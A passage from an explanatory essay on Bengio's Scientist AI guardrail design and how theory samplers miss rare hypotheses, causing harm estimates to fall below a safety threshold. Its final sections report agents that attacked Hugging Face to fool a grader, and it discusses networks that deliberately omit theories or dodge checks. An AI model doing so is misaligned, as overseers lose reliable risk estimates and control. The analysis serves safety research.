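Here π(T) is the probability that the pretrained model gives to the answer T, and α is the strength of the bias. The best sampler for a reward with a KL penalty is proportional to π(T) × exp(R(T) / β), as the section on reverse KL explained. Substituting the biased reward gives

q(T) ∝ π(T)^γ × exp(quality(T) / β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Any positive α therefore sharpens the pretrained distribution. When several answers have the same quality, the most typical one gets a larger share of the probability.

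In the running example, 6,000 passages about A and two about D make A 3,000 times as probable as D. If α equals β, γ is 2 and the ratio rises to nine million. The tuned model would then propose D about once in 12 million draws, assuming the raters considered all four theories equally good. The exponent applies to how common a theory is in text, so D's slightly better fit to the data does not offset its rarity.

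*Verbalized Sampling* tested for the bias using 6,874 pairs of answers that people had rated for correctness and overall helpfulness. Both answers in a pair had the same correctness rating. Raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful, and the estimated α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which pretrained model was used to measure typicality. This is strong evidence for the bias, but the estimates don't give the value of γ for a theory sampler. They are based on probability per token, whereas the formula uses the probability of the whole answer, and the raters were not judging scientific theories.

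More data would not remove the bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that even a perfect estimate of raters' preferences preserves their taste for conventional answers. It also found that supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, does not inherently narrow the output. Depending on the model and dataset, the result could be too narrow or too varied, and fine-tuning could bring it closer to the target from either side.

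A tuned model may still be able to describe answers it no longer gives. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) asked models to choose among options that should have been equally likely, and over 94 per cent of the calls produced the same option. In some cases the preferred option's logit was more than 14 nats above the others', which makes it over a million times as probable as each of them at a temperature of 1. Doubling the temperature would still leave it about 1,100 times as probable. So a language model might give D a reasonable probability when asked about it, and still almost never propose it.

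Verbalized sampling exploits this gap. The user asks for several answers, such as five, with a probability for each, instead of just one answer. In creative writing, this raised diversity to between 1.6 and 2.1 times that of direct prompting and recovered about two thirds of the pretrained model's diversity. But for a theory sampler, even full recovery would only restore the frequencies of the corpus. D would appear once in 5,000 draws instead of once in 12 million, which is still 50 times too rarely.

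### How early the narrowing starts

Preference tuning may not be the main cause. Fortier, Chen and West argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) that models acquire narrow preferences in pretraining and that later training reveals and amplifies them. They fine-tuned a pretrained Llama model with eight billion parameters on about 1,000 examples, 30 of which taught it how to answer requests for metaphors. None of these concerned the five topics they later tested, yet the tuned model clearly favoured one image for four of the five.

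They then added one metaphor per topic to the training data. If the metaphor used the model's most common image for that topic, the image appeared in 48 to 92 per cent of answers, compared with 1 to 12 per cent if it used the sixth most common. Deliberately odd metaphors about food did not appear in the answers after a single example, but one about time did after five to seven repetitions.

The preferences also appeared without fine-tuning. The pretrained Llama model produced varied metaphors for time when given a plain text to complete, but when the prompt began with the words "Sure! Happy to help", 87 per cent of them compared time to a river. Fortier and colleagues report from a preliminary analysis that the frequency of an image in the pretraining text does not by itself predict which image will dominate. The proportional model used for D above is therefore a simplification, since a proposal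 can be rarer or more common than its frequency in the corpus suggests.

Metaphors for time are a convenient test because anyone can count the images, but no metaphor for time is correct. A model may repeat its most common answers less often when it has data to read than when it writes about time without any.

Other evidence for narrow output relies on similarity scores, which are easy to misread. Jiang and colleagues (2025) reported that different language models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests, an effect they called the "Artificial Hivemind". They compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, which naturally have little in common. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter comparison, with pairs of answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas. Between 20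 and 32 per cent of these pairs still passed the original threshold for near-identical answers.

The original pairs still passed that threshold two to three times as often, so some of the convergence was real. Of 750 metaphors for time from 15 models, 80.5 per cent involved a river, and the rest formed a long tail of rarer images. Much of the tail came from answers that listed several metaphors. Answers that gave only one were less varied than an even split between two images would be. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably increased measured diversity. They note that nobody collected human answers, so we can't tell from the existing data whether the models are more alike than people would be.

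### Diversity in scientific hypotheses

The most relevant test for a theory sampler uses problems for which researchers know every acceptable answer. *HypoSpace* (2025) uses problems small enough for a computer to list all the hypotheses that fit the observations. It measures how many of a model's proposals are valid, how many are distinct, and what share of the full list the model recovers. As the lists grew, recent models often kept a high rate of valid proposals but concentrated on a few hypotheses. Checking validity alone would have missed this failure.

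Using several models adds only a little diversity. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) compared ten hypotheses from one model with ten hypotheses from ten different models on a set of materials-science papers. The effective number of distinct hypotheses was 2.9 for the single model and 3.6 for the ten models, on a scale where ten unrelated hypotheses would score 10. The absolute numbers are uncertain because the scale depends on similarity scores, and hypotheses about the same paper share vocabulary. The small difference between them is more informative because the same problem affects both batches.

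As the earlier calculation for 64 samplers showed, a group gains little if its members fail for the same reason. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* warns that models trained on similar literature may reproduce the same consensus and the same errors, and recommends independent datasets, priors and search procedures. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* found no evidence that models from the same company had more similar ideas than models from different companies. It suggests that training text and methods may have become much alike across the industry.

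The evidence on research ideas is milder. In a pilot study for *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a language model suggested one research direction to each of 24 AI researchers, based on their biographies and publication titles. The 24 suggestions formed 22 distinct groups, and the only repeats were two pairs, both on measuring uncertainty in medical images, a heavily cited theme. But each researcher's prompt was different, which would make the answers vary even if the model tended strongly towards certain ideas.

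Xu and colleagues then built a system that generates several directions for each researcher and chooses among them, penalizing overlap with suggestions already made to others. On 95 researchers, this lowered the average similarity between a suggestion and its closest neighbour from 0.663 to 0.608, with almost no loss of fit to the researchers' skills. Because the method only selects from the directions it has generated, it cannot supply an idea that is missing from them.

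Better prompts may help a model generate hypotheses it would otherwise miss. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that separate sessions with a model gave less diverse product ideas than separate people did. Combining two prompting strategies, one of which asked the model to reason step by step, produced more diversity than the human group had. Low diversity is therefore not a fixed property of language models, but a diverse set of ideas can still omit D.

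*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) comes closer to a coverage test by comparing the distribution of model-generated ideas with that of ideas in human papers. However, a model that matched human papers perfectly would also reproduce their fashions.

### Theories from memory and from the literature

A language model can read papers before proposing a theory, so it doesn't have to rely on what it remembers from training. Jansen, Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale*, measured the difference this makes. They wrote 100 queries about topics in AI and language processing. GPT-4.1 generated theories for each query, either from memory or after their system had found up to 100 relevant papers and extracted the evidence from them. The instructions asked for either accuracy or novelty. The four conditions produced 2,856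 theories, most with one or two laws.

To check the laws, a second model derived predictions from each one and looked for tests of them in papers from July to December 2025, which the generating model had not seen.

| Measure | Accuracy, memory | Accuracy, papers | Novelty, memory | Novelty, papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions supported, where tested | 88% | 90% | 34% | 61% |
| Laws with at least one test | 45% | 51% | 4% | 16% |
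| Generating model's own estimate that a law is true | 79% | 83% | 67% | 76% |

Giving the model papers made little difference when the goal was accuracy. It nearly doubled the share of supported predictions when the goal was novelty, though the figure for the model working from memory alone is based on only 34 laws. The system with papers costs almost seven times as much to run.

Jansen and colleagues also repeated the same queries many times. The model soon produced only duplicates when it worked from memory, but repeated itself less often when it based its theories on papers. When they compared the two methods, 32 per cent of laws from one had no duplicate among 40 theories from the other. Generating more theories from memory would therefore not have replaced using the papers, and each method produced theories that the other tended to miss.

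Reading can also anchor a model to what it has read. Under the accuracy instruction, a judge model found a new explanation in 79 per cent of the laws generated from memory but in only 49 per cent of those based on papers. "New" means absent from the retrieved papers, so some of this gap is expected, because only one method had seen them.

The test is biased towards popular theories. Jansen and colleagues point out that negative results often go unreported, so contradicting evidence is harder to find and the success rates may be too high. Almost nobody had tested the most novel laws, and a correct but unfashionable theory like D would probably have gone untested too.

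### Fine-tuning towards the posterior

A GFlowNet objective could correct the weights a language model gives to different hypotheses. If the model proposed hypothesis A too often compared with hypothesis B, a modest number of draws would correct the balance, however often people had written about A.

This can happen only after the sampler has visited D for the first time. If each theory took one second to score, a pretrained model that proposes D once in 5,000 draws would reach it after about 83 minutes on average. The preference-tuned model in the example, which proposes D once in 12 million draws, would need about 140 days. This is a good reason to start from a pretrained model, or to use verbalized sampling for exploration, even though a tuned model is easier to instruct.

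*Towards Diverse Scientific Hypothesis Search with Large Language Models* (2026) uses parallel tempering, a method from statistical physics, to explore more widely. It keeps several pools of hypotheses at different temperatures. In hotter pools, a poor score counts for less, so the search can pass through bad hypotheses to reach good ones. This reduced the collapse onto a few ideas, but when the total number of evaluations is fixed, each extra pool leaves fewer for the others.

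The score itself can inherit the corpus's omissions. Description lengths are awkward to compute for theories in ordinary language, so engineers may be tempted to use the language model's own probabilities as the prior. With the filtered passage counts as the prior and the same likelihoods as before, D's posterior would be about 0.0002, and even a perfectly trained sampler would reproduce the omission.

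Paraphrases cause a similar problem. A theory in ordinary language has many wordings, and an objective that scores each text separately rewards the theory once for every wording. If A had ten equally short wordings and each of the other theories had one, D's share would drop from 0.01 to 0.0016. To address the general issue, the Scientist AI plan calls for turning text into logical statements, so that the system computes the probability that a statement is true rather than the probability that someone would choose those words.

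### Marking who claimed what

Fornasiere and colleagues propose to rewrite the training data to attribute each claim to its source. "The Sun revolves around the Earth" is false, but it is true that Ptolemy wrote it. The system then has to infer whether the original claim is true. In their example, someone floods the internet with the claim that the Earth is flat. An ordinary model would become more likely to repeat it, while a model trained on attributed claims would mainly learn more about the people who make it.

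With attribution, an estimator would no longer count the 6,000 passages about A as 6,000 pieces of evidence, and it could detect that most of them copied the same textbook. But attribution can only mark claims that are in the corpus, so it doesn't help with a theory that nobody published or that a filter removed. The generator is also still trained on far more text about A than about D, so its proposals may remain skewed towards A even if the estimator's judgements are sound.

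### Supplying every published theory

To repair this more directly, Bengio suggests making sure the system considers every theory humans have written down. The data would rule out the bad ones, such as conspiracy theories. The system should then predict any harm that a person could have predicted using a plausible published theory.

During training, engineers could give the sampler each published theory as an extra trajectory. A theory's popularity would then matter much less, because a theory from one obscure paper would get the same initial exposure as one found in every textbook. The training signal would also be strong, because trajectory balance gives a large loss on a supplied theory that the sampler almost never produces.

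Training on a supplied theory once might not be enough to raise its probability. In the metaphor experiment, a single odd example had no detectable effect, while five to seven copies did. That experiment used ordinary fine-tuning, and a GFlowNet loss may behave differently, but engineers should still check that the probability of each supplied theory has risen.

Publications also rarely contain complete theories. Most describe a piece, such as one mechanism, which someone must translate into a form that a program can score. Bengio defines the correct hypothesis as one at least as good as the best a human could conceive by combining pieces of existing theories. Reading every paper supplies only the pieces, so if D combines two of them, the sampler still has to find that pair. A library of 100,000 partial theories contains about five billion pairs, and scoring them all at one second each would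 take a single machine nearly 160 years.

Bengio acknowledges that modes could still be missing, "but only for theories that humans also miss." This is less reassuring if humans miss many good theories.

### Unconceived alternatives

The philosopher of science Kyle Stanford argues that humans probably miss important hypotheses. Scientists often list the possible explanations, rule out all but one and accept the one that remains. This works only if the list includes the truth. According to Stanford, it often did not, because scientists repeatedly failed to think of theories that the evidence of their time already supported well and that later scientists accepted. His main examples come from nineteenth-century theories of heredity. He infers that today's scientists are probably in the same position. *HypoSpace* cites his work to support its premise that the same observations can fit several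 explanations.

Unconceived theories are missing from the normalising sum in Bayes' theorem. If they held 20 per cent of the posterior, every known theory would look 25 per cent more probable than it is.

One reply is that the past is a poor guide because science is now much larger and most of the research ever done is recent, so thousands of specialists may find alternatives that a few Victorian naturalists overlooked. Stanford answers that peer review and competition for grants make modern science more conservative, so having more scientists need not produce a wider variety of theories. The bias towards positive findings is consistent with his answer, but it doesn't establish that scientists miss whole theories.

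Another reply is that unconceived theories exist but usually don't matter, because later theories tend to keep the successful predictions of earlier ones. Engineers can still design a bridge with Newton's mechanics, although physicists have replaced it as a fundamental theory. This reply is more useful for a guardrail, because missing a theory does no damage if a known theory gives the same probability of harm. The reply is strongest for familiar actions in well-tested conditions. If nobody has tried an action, there are no successful predictions about it for later theories to keep, and an unconceived theory could be the only one that predicts harm.

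### The dispute over new axioms

A sampler that invented its own theories could go beyond the human list. Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues that language models can't do this for the most fundamental theories. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, Zahavy accepts in his position paper "LLMs can't jump" that language models can find patterns, derive consequences, and choose the best explanation from known candidates. But he thinks they can't invent a cause that no existing text describes.

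Zahavy's central example is general relativity. Newton's physics fitted the data extremely well, and astronomers had explained a small anomaly in Mercury's orbit with a supposed hidden planet, Vulcan. Zahavy argues that a system that learns by reducing error would have done the same, because it would have had almost no error to reduce. Einstein instead imagined what a falling person would feel. Zahavy suggests that AI systems might make such leaps with the help of simulated worlds they can intervene in.

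The argument about errors is weaker against a theory sampler than against a system that seeks one best explanation. A sampler's training signal comes from a theory's score, so general relativity would have earned a score as soon as something proposed it, even without an anomaly. A physicist of that time could have described the Vulcan theory more briefly than general relativity, which would have given it a higher prior, but each failed search for the planet would have lowered its likelihood.

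Zahavy concedes that a language model could probably derive general relativity if someone supplied Einstein's assumptions, but would a model ever propose them itself? The assumptions can be put into ordinary words, such as that a freely falling person does not feel their own weight, so a language model gives them some probability, perhaps an extremely small one. Saying that a model cannot propose them is therefore mathematically too strong, though it could be true in practice for any feasible number of draws. A current model producing general relativity wouldn't settle the question, because the theory is in its training data. A fairer test would train a model only on text written before 1905 and score its theories of gravity against the orbit of Mercury.

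## Rare theories and the risk estimates that depend on them

Even if a perfectly trained sampler produces every theory with exactly its posterior probability, a risk estimate can still leave out a rare theory because it rests on a limited number of draws. We have seen that 100 draws from such a sampler miss D 37 per cent of the time. They miss a theory with a probability of 0.001 about 90 per cent of the time.

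As a rule of thumb, 3/p draws give a 95 per cent chance of drawing a theory with probability p at least once. D therefore needs 300 draws, and the rarer theory needs 3,000. In LawZero's 2026 design, the Explainer proposes only a few small sets of statements for each question. If these amounted to ten independent draws of a theory, they would miss D nine times out of ten.

The loss is most dangerous when only one rare theory predicts a harm, and less so when many predict the same harm. If a hundred theories each have a posterior probability of 0.001, their combined probability is 0.1, so 100 draws would almost certainly include several of them.

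### Decoding settings that remove the tail

Language models usually generate text with truncated decoding. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable next tokens, while nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold such as 0.95. Both methods set the probability of every other token to zero and rescale the remaining probabilities, which prevents an unlikely token from making the text incoherent.

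Nucleus sampling at 0.95 works token by token, so its effect on D depends on where D becomes improbable. If D requires one choice with a probability of 0.01, truncation can remove that choice and make D impossible. If D instead requires two choices with a probability of 0.1 each, and the only alternative to each has a probability of 0.9, truncation keeps both because 0.9 alone does not reach 0.95. If nucleus sampling worked on whole theories, it would remove D in either case and keep A, B and C, whose probabilities add up to 0.99.

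Long theories are more likely to be excluded because a single forbidden token rules out the whole theory. By the same calculation as for small errors, a sampler that loses one per cent of the probability at each step can write only 13 per cent of the 200-token theories that the full sampler would have written.

More draws can recover a theory missed by chance, but not one that truncation has excluded. A theory sampler needs truncation less than a chatbot does, because a program or an estimator can score each theory and discard the nonsense. Engineers can turn truncation off, but a setting carried over from ordinary text generation could exclude D even if nothing went wrong in training.

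### The guardrail calculation

So far D has predicted certain harm and the other theories none. To make the case more realistic, suppose that the action causes serious harm with probability 0.9 under D and 0.001 under A, B and C. The posterior average is

0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.00999

or about 1 per cent. Without D, the estimate is 0.1 per cent. A guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 per cent should block the action, but would let it through if D were missing.

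The guardrail can fail even if the sampler sometimes produces D. If the sampler produces D with probability q and keeps the other three in proportion, the estimate is 0.001 + 0.899q. This exceeds the threshold only if q is above 0.00445, so the guardrail fails once D's coverage drops below about 0.45. With a threshold of 0.2 per cent, the guardrail would work down to a coverage of about 0.11. But at 0.1 per cent, it would start blocking actions that carry only the background risk.

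Even a perfect sampler can give the wrong answer when the batch is small.

| Draws from a perfect sampler | Chance of no copy of D | Chance that the average is below 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 90% |
| 100 | 37% | 37% |
| 300 | 5% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 3% |

With 300 draws, one copy of D raises the average only to 0.4 per cent, so it takes two copies to trigger the guardrail. The estimates are correct on average over many batches, but a guardrail acts on a single batch. If an AI agent could resubmit the same action and get a fresh check of 100 draws each time, it would get the action through within five attempts about 90 per cent of the time. Keeping every theory found in earlier checks, with its score, could hold that figure at 37 per cent.

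Bengio suggests putting a confidence interval around the estimate and making a conservative decision. An interval based on the spread of the draws would fail if none of the 100 draws is D, because they would all predict 0.001 and the interval would have no width. A more careful calculation allows for theories that have not been drawn. If 100 independent draws contain no theory of some kind, we can be 95 per cent confident that the sampler produces that kind less than about 3 per cent of the time. Assuming that the unseen theories predict harm with certainty, about 750 draws without a dangerous theory would bring the upper limit on the risk below 0.5 per cent. This accounts for missing D by chance, but a sampler that never produces D would also give this low limit.

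The guardrail that Bengio and colleagues define in 2026 withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, ln[p / (1 − p)], by at least α compared with saying nothing. Subtracting the background risk in this way makes very strict thresholds possible. We can apply the same test to the action, assuming that doing nothing carries a risk of 0.001 under every theory. With D included, the action raises the log-odds by 2.3. Without D, the increase is exactly zero, so the guardrail allows the action for any α above zero, however small.

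### Averaging and worst-case rules

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, imagine a committee whose members hold different theories that fit the data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its members' predictions, the correct member may be outvoted. Adopting the highest harm prediction instead ensures that the committee never underestimates the risk.

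Real theories differ in plausibility, so the paper's rule is to select the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and predicted harm, and to use that theory's harm prediction as a cautious bound. In the example, the products are 0.0006 for A, 0.0003 for B, 0.00009 for C and 0.009 for D, so the rule selects D.

| Rule | Estimate with all four theories | Estimate without D |
|---|---|---|
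| Posterior average | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| Harm predicted by the selected theory | 90% | 0.1% |

When D is missing from the candidates, the average falls tenfold and the cautious bound falls 900-fold. The worst-case rule is far more protective than averaging if D is included, but no better without it.

The worst-case rule makes better use of a small batch than the average does, because a single copy of D is enough to trigger it. With 1,000 draws from a perfect sampler, the worst-case rule would miss the danger 0.004 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for the average.

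Averaging works better than the worst-case rule when many similar theories share the probability. Suppose D consists of 20 variants, each with a posterior probability of 0.0005 and the same prediction of harm. Each variant's product is then 0.00045, which is less than A's 0.0006, so the worst-case rule selects A and puts the risk at 0.1 per cent. The average is still 1 per cent, and losing one or two variants would barely change it. A guardrail could block an action if either rule's risk estimate was too high, but this would also block more harmless actions.

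The 2024 paper proves that the cautious bound eventually holds if the observations are independent draws from one source and the true theory has a nonzero prior. As data accumulate, the exact posterior concentrates on the true theory. Each observation raises the log odds of the true theory against a rival by, on average, the KL divergence between their predictions. If D were true and the divergence between its predictions and A's were 0.02 nats, it would take about 205 more observations for D to become as probable as A.

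This is a theorem about the exact posterior, so the observations raise D's probability only if something computes D's score. Bengio and colleagues also note that if the true theory is outside the set, the posterior concentrates on the theories whose predictions are closest to those of the true theory. More data would then make the system increasingly confident in A, B or C, all of which underestimate the harm.

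### What an estimator can check

Can a trustworthy estimator make up for an unreliable generator? Fornasiere and colleagues base their argument for a lower standard on the theory of proof systems, in which a limited but trustworthy verifier checks the work of a powerful but untrusted prover. The verifier accepts a claim only if the prover supplies a valid proof, so a prover who supplies nothing can prevent the verifier from accepting a true claim but cannot make it accept a false one.

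A guardrail gets the same protection only if it requires proof that an action is safe before allowing it. If it blocks an action only when the generator produces a plausible theory of harm, it will approve the action when the generator produces none.

Bengio describes a stronger arrangement, in which a neural network would have to prove that no theory combines enough plausibility with enough predicted harm to exceed the threshold. His collaborator David Dalrymple proposes exploring one method, branch and bound. A program divides the theories into groups, calculates an upper limit on the danger in each group, and rules out the groups whose limit is low enough. This would cover theories that nobody has proposed, and a failed proof would lead to caution. But the method needs useful upper limits for whole groups of theories, and it is unclear how to get them for arbitrary programs. Bengio's fallback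 is a search good enough that finding no dangerous theory gives some confidence that none exists, though it can still miss D.

The estimator may also account for theories that the generator does not propose. If the Predictor has learned enough about D's mechanism, its direct, single-pass estimate could be 1 per cent even though the average over A, B and C is 0.1 per cent. The two estimates should agree, so the difference would show that theories outside the list hold at least 0.9 per cent of the probability. A guardrail that used the higher estimate would block the action.

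One of the 2026 requirements could help the Predictor learn about D. When the system explains a document that asserts a claim, the Explainer must include the truth of that claim among its latent statements. If a training document asserts D, the Predictor must therefore assign D a probability, even if the Explainer would not otherwise have proposed it. But this rule applies when the system explains that document, not when it later judges an action, and it does not cover a theory that nobody has asserted.

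The direct answer also might not stay at 1 per cent. Training rewards the Predictor for making its probabilities consistent, which it might do by lowering the direct answer to 0.1 per cent, since the theory that would raise the average has not been proposed. Fornasiere and colleagues also want predictions to pass through an explicit causal model, which the generator helps to build, because this makes hidden goals easier to find. Enforcing this strictly could keep the estimator's knowledge of D out of the final answer.

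The 2026 paper's accuracy argument does not rule out this failure. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor epistemically cautious if it is rarely confident where the posterior is not. At a level of 0.005, an answer below 0.0025 counts as a failure if the posterior is above 0.005, so answering 0.001 when the posterior gives 0.00999 is a failure. They prove that such failures become rare as training continues, but the proof assumes that the Predictor's answers converge to the posterior on the questions people ask, and a lasting omission of D could violate that assumption.

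### Importance weighting

If the sampler still produces D, but too rarely, engineers can correct the estimate with importance weighting, which weights each draw by its theory's score divided by the sampler's probability of producing that theory. Suppose the sampler produces D with probability 0.001, a tenth of the correct figure, and keeps the other theories in the correct proportions to one another. Each draw of D then counts about ten times as much as a draw of A, and with enough draws the estimate returns to 1 per cent.

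With few draws, the estimate is erratic. About 90 per cent of batches of 100 draws contain no D and give an estimate of 0.1 per cent. A batch with one copy of D gives 8.4 per cent.

*Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021) traces such instability to a few very large weights, which occur when the sampler fits the target poorly. It also describes a common remedy, capping the weights. In the example, capping D's weight at 3 would make the estimate 0.37 per cent, even with unlimited draws, and the guardrail would allow the action. The most undersampled theories have the largest weights, so capping them brings back part of the omission.

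*The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows that, in a fairly general setting, the number of draws importance weighting needs is roughly the exponential of the forward KL divergence. For the earlier sampler with q(D) at 0.000001, that divergence was 0.082 nats, so the formula gives about one draw, which is clearly too few for a risk estimate that depends almost entirely on D.

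The reason is that the formula averages the logarithm of the weights, which reduces the influence of rare, large ones. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) points this out and applies the same result to rare events by changing the target to the distribution given that the event occurs. For the action in the example, the probabilities of the theories given harm are 0.90 for D, 0.06 for A, 0.03 for B and 0.01 for C. With this target, the formula gives about 46 draws for a perfect sampler and about 184,000 for the sampler that almost never produces D.

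These figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates. After 184,000 draws, there is an 83 per cent chance that D has not appeared. One term in the paper's error bound shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of draws, so halving it takes 16 times as many draws.

If the sampler never produces D, there is no copy of D to weight. If it produces A, B and C in their correct proportions, they all get equal weights, as in the forward-KL estimate described earlier. The effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², where w is the weight of each draw, then takes its best possible value, so the usual warning sign of a low effective sample size is absent.

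### Asking only for theories that predict harm

Bengio proposes looking for dangerous theories directly, by sampling theories on the condition that the action causes harm. He compares this to a person who hesitates after thinking of a plausible way a plan could end in disaster. A perfect conditional sampler would produce D about 90 per cent of the time, so two draws would find it with 99 per cent probability. It would take 458 ordinary draws from the posterior to reach the same probability.

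Averaging these draws directly would wrongly put the risk at 81 per cent, because they assume that harm occurs. They are useful as proposals, which a program can then score and weight correctly.

Bengio's design limits how much this can help, because the same network produces theories with and without the condition. He therefore expects a mode missing from one output to be missing from the other. If the network gives D no probability, the conditional sampler returns A, B and C with their one-in-a-thousand accidents. If it gives D a probability of 0.000001 and applies the condition correctly, D appears about once in 1,100 draws instead of once in a million. So the method works well for a theory that is merely rare, and can sometimes recover one whose probability the sampler greatly underestimates.

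The two outputs might not be perfectly consistent in practice. Asking the network how an action could go wrong gives it a different input, and patterns it learned from past accidents might lead it to D. Engineers could then use D to correct the general sampler.

### Training a second network on the theories

In the 2025 design, the inference machine learns from theories that the world model produces. If D never appears among them, the training data imply a risk of 0.1 per cent. A larger network and more synthetic data would bring the inference machine closer to this wrong figure. It would still score very high for accuracy when tested on new theories from the same world model. Correcting the world model later would not help until engineers retrained the inference machine.

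Bengio and colleagues compare synthetic data to the games a Go program plays against itself. The rules of Go are short and known, so the program can generate as many games as its computers allow. The comparison depends on the rules being complete. If the rule against repeating a position were missing, the program could play millions of games and become excellent at a game slightly different from Go.

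Omissions can accumulate when each model is trained on the previous one's output. Suppose each new sampler reproduces the exact frequencies in 100 draws from its predecessor. D is missing from the first batch 37 per cent of the time. Once gone, it cannot return, so it is missing from the fifth batch about 73 per cent of the time. Eventually only one theory survives, with a 60 per cent chance that it is A and a 1 per cent chance that it is D. No step is biased against D, and its expected frequency is always 1 per cent. Real networks don't copy frequencies so exactly, and may keep a little probability on theories absent from their data.

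Researchers call the resulting deterioration model collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that it typically appears within a few generations when training includes too little fresh real data. According to *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026), theory predicts that models inevitably lose variety if synthetic data replace the real data in each generation, but remain stable in the long run if synthetic data are added to the real data.

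*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a thesis, proves a lower bound on the damage from full replacement when the data follow a bell curve. The exponent in the bound grows with the square of the number of generations. For 10,000 samples with 100 effective dimensions, the total variation distance is at least 0.0025 after ten generations and at least 0.63 after 200. The thesis argues that keeping even one per cent of real data changes the outcome, while the review describes work in which a high enough share of real data is critical. The amount needed probably depends on the model and on what counts as collapse.

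The definition of collapse matters a great deal for D. *Context Collapse* (2026) distinguishes a rise in average error from "coverage collapse", in which rare data become under-represented and models handle only common cases. Much of the theory measures average error, which could stay stable while D disappeared. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) lists "tail-forgetting" among the proposed mechanisms of collapse and reports that researchers are still studying the conditions under which such risks appear in large-scale training.

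Adding synthetic data to the original data preserves only what the original data contained. A language model's original data is human text. The equivalent for a theory sampler would be draws from the true posterior, which nobody has. Keeping all of the first world model's theories would preserve D only if that model had produced it.

*SynthSentry* (2026) lists other remedies, including using a verification signal to select good synthetic data. It notes that these remedies assume the developer controls the training loop, knows which model generated the data, or has labels. The developers of a Scientist AI would control the training loop and could use each theory's score as the verification signal.

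Even so, D would have to come from outside the sampler, for example from the scientific literature or from a search that doesn't use the trained network. Engineers would also have to give D the right weight. If D made up a tenth of the inference machine's training data, the machine would learn a risk of about 9 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

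## What separates a blind spot from a deliberate omission

If an engineer finds that a sampler produces theory D once in a million draws instead of once in a hundred, they know the size of the error but not its cause. The search for theories may never have reached D, or the network may leave D out because of the effects of omitting it. Both causes produce the same output, so the engineer has to find out what the omission depends on.

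### A counterfactual criterion

An omission is deliberate if it depends on the effects it would have, and a blind spot if the network would make it whatever the effects. To test which it is, researchers can keep the evidence and theory D the same, change only the effects of omitting D, and check whether the network still omits it.

In the running example, only D predicts serious harm from an action, so omitting D leads the guardrail to approve it. We can compare this world with a second one that has the same data, theories and action, but also a mechanical lock that stops the action whatever the sampler produces. A network that never found D omits it in both worlds. A network that omits D to get the action approved has no reason to do so in the second world, because the lock would stop the action anyway. D must be the same in both worlds, since a version that predicted no harm would be a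 different theory, perhaps with a different score.

The effects that matter are the ones the network expects. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe OpenAI agents that found a shortcut to the answers in a cybersecurity test. The agents believed that an automated grader would inspect their activity records and reject such answers, so they attacked the company Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the grader worked and make their results look legitimate. The grader did not inspect those records, so the agents' behaviour depended on a consequence they wrongly expected. Likewise, the lock in the second world makes a difference only if the network can learn about it.

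A network can also omit D out of habit. Suppose developers reward a network when users approve of its answers, and users dislike hearing about D. The trained network may leave D out without predicting the effects, and the lock would not change its behaviour. The effects shaped the omission during training, so the comparison has to cover training as well.

| How the omission arose | If its effects change when the network is in use | If its effects change during training |
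|---|---|---|
| Training never reached D | D stays missing | D stays missing |
| Training rewarded the network for users' reactions | D stays missing | D returns |
| The network predicts the effects and acts on them | D returns | Depends on how the network acquired its goal |

Only an omission that survives both changes is a blind spot.

Fornasiere and colleagues similarly define a goal-directed agent as one that prefers one of two otherwise equal outcomes. An ordinary classifier trained to give its data a high likelihood has no such preference, but it would have one if its designers artificially counted one class twice.

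### Why the cause matters

The guardrail lets the action through whatever caused the omission, but the cause matters when engineers try to repair the sampler. If D is missing because training never reached it, drawing more samples, exploring better or supplying D directly may fix the problem, and nothing in the network would counteract the fix. Bengio and colleagues (2025) contrast the Scientist AI, whose answers should improve with more computing power, with ordinary language models, which have become more prone to deceive as computing power has increased. Some misbehaviour, such as reward tampering, may appear only once a system has enough computing power to discover it.

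A strategic network might adapt to the fix by producing D whenever it expected a check, or by producing D and dropping another theory that would have blocked the same action. In an April 2026 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, Bengio described attempts to patch today's AI systems as a game of cat and mouse, because a sufficiently clever system will find a way around each patch. A deliberate omission also casts doubt on the network's other answers, whereas an accidental failure to find D is little evidence about whether the network is honest elsewhere.

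### Training that ignores consequences

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio et al., 2026) argues that its training method is very unlikely to produce a Predictor that hides harm. The argument concerns the Predictor's final answers, including those that average over the Explainer's proposals, so a missing theory counts as an error if it changes an answer.

The argument begins with consequence-invariance, which requires that nothing in the training objective, the updates or the choice between saved versions of the network reward a Predictor for the consequences of its answers. The Predictor still learns to forecast the effects of actions, including those of its own answers. The training data are fixed in advance. If people later observe what the answers led to, they can add those observations to the dataset for a new training run, but only as ordinary evidence.

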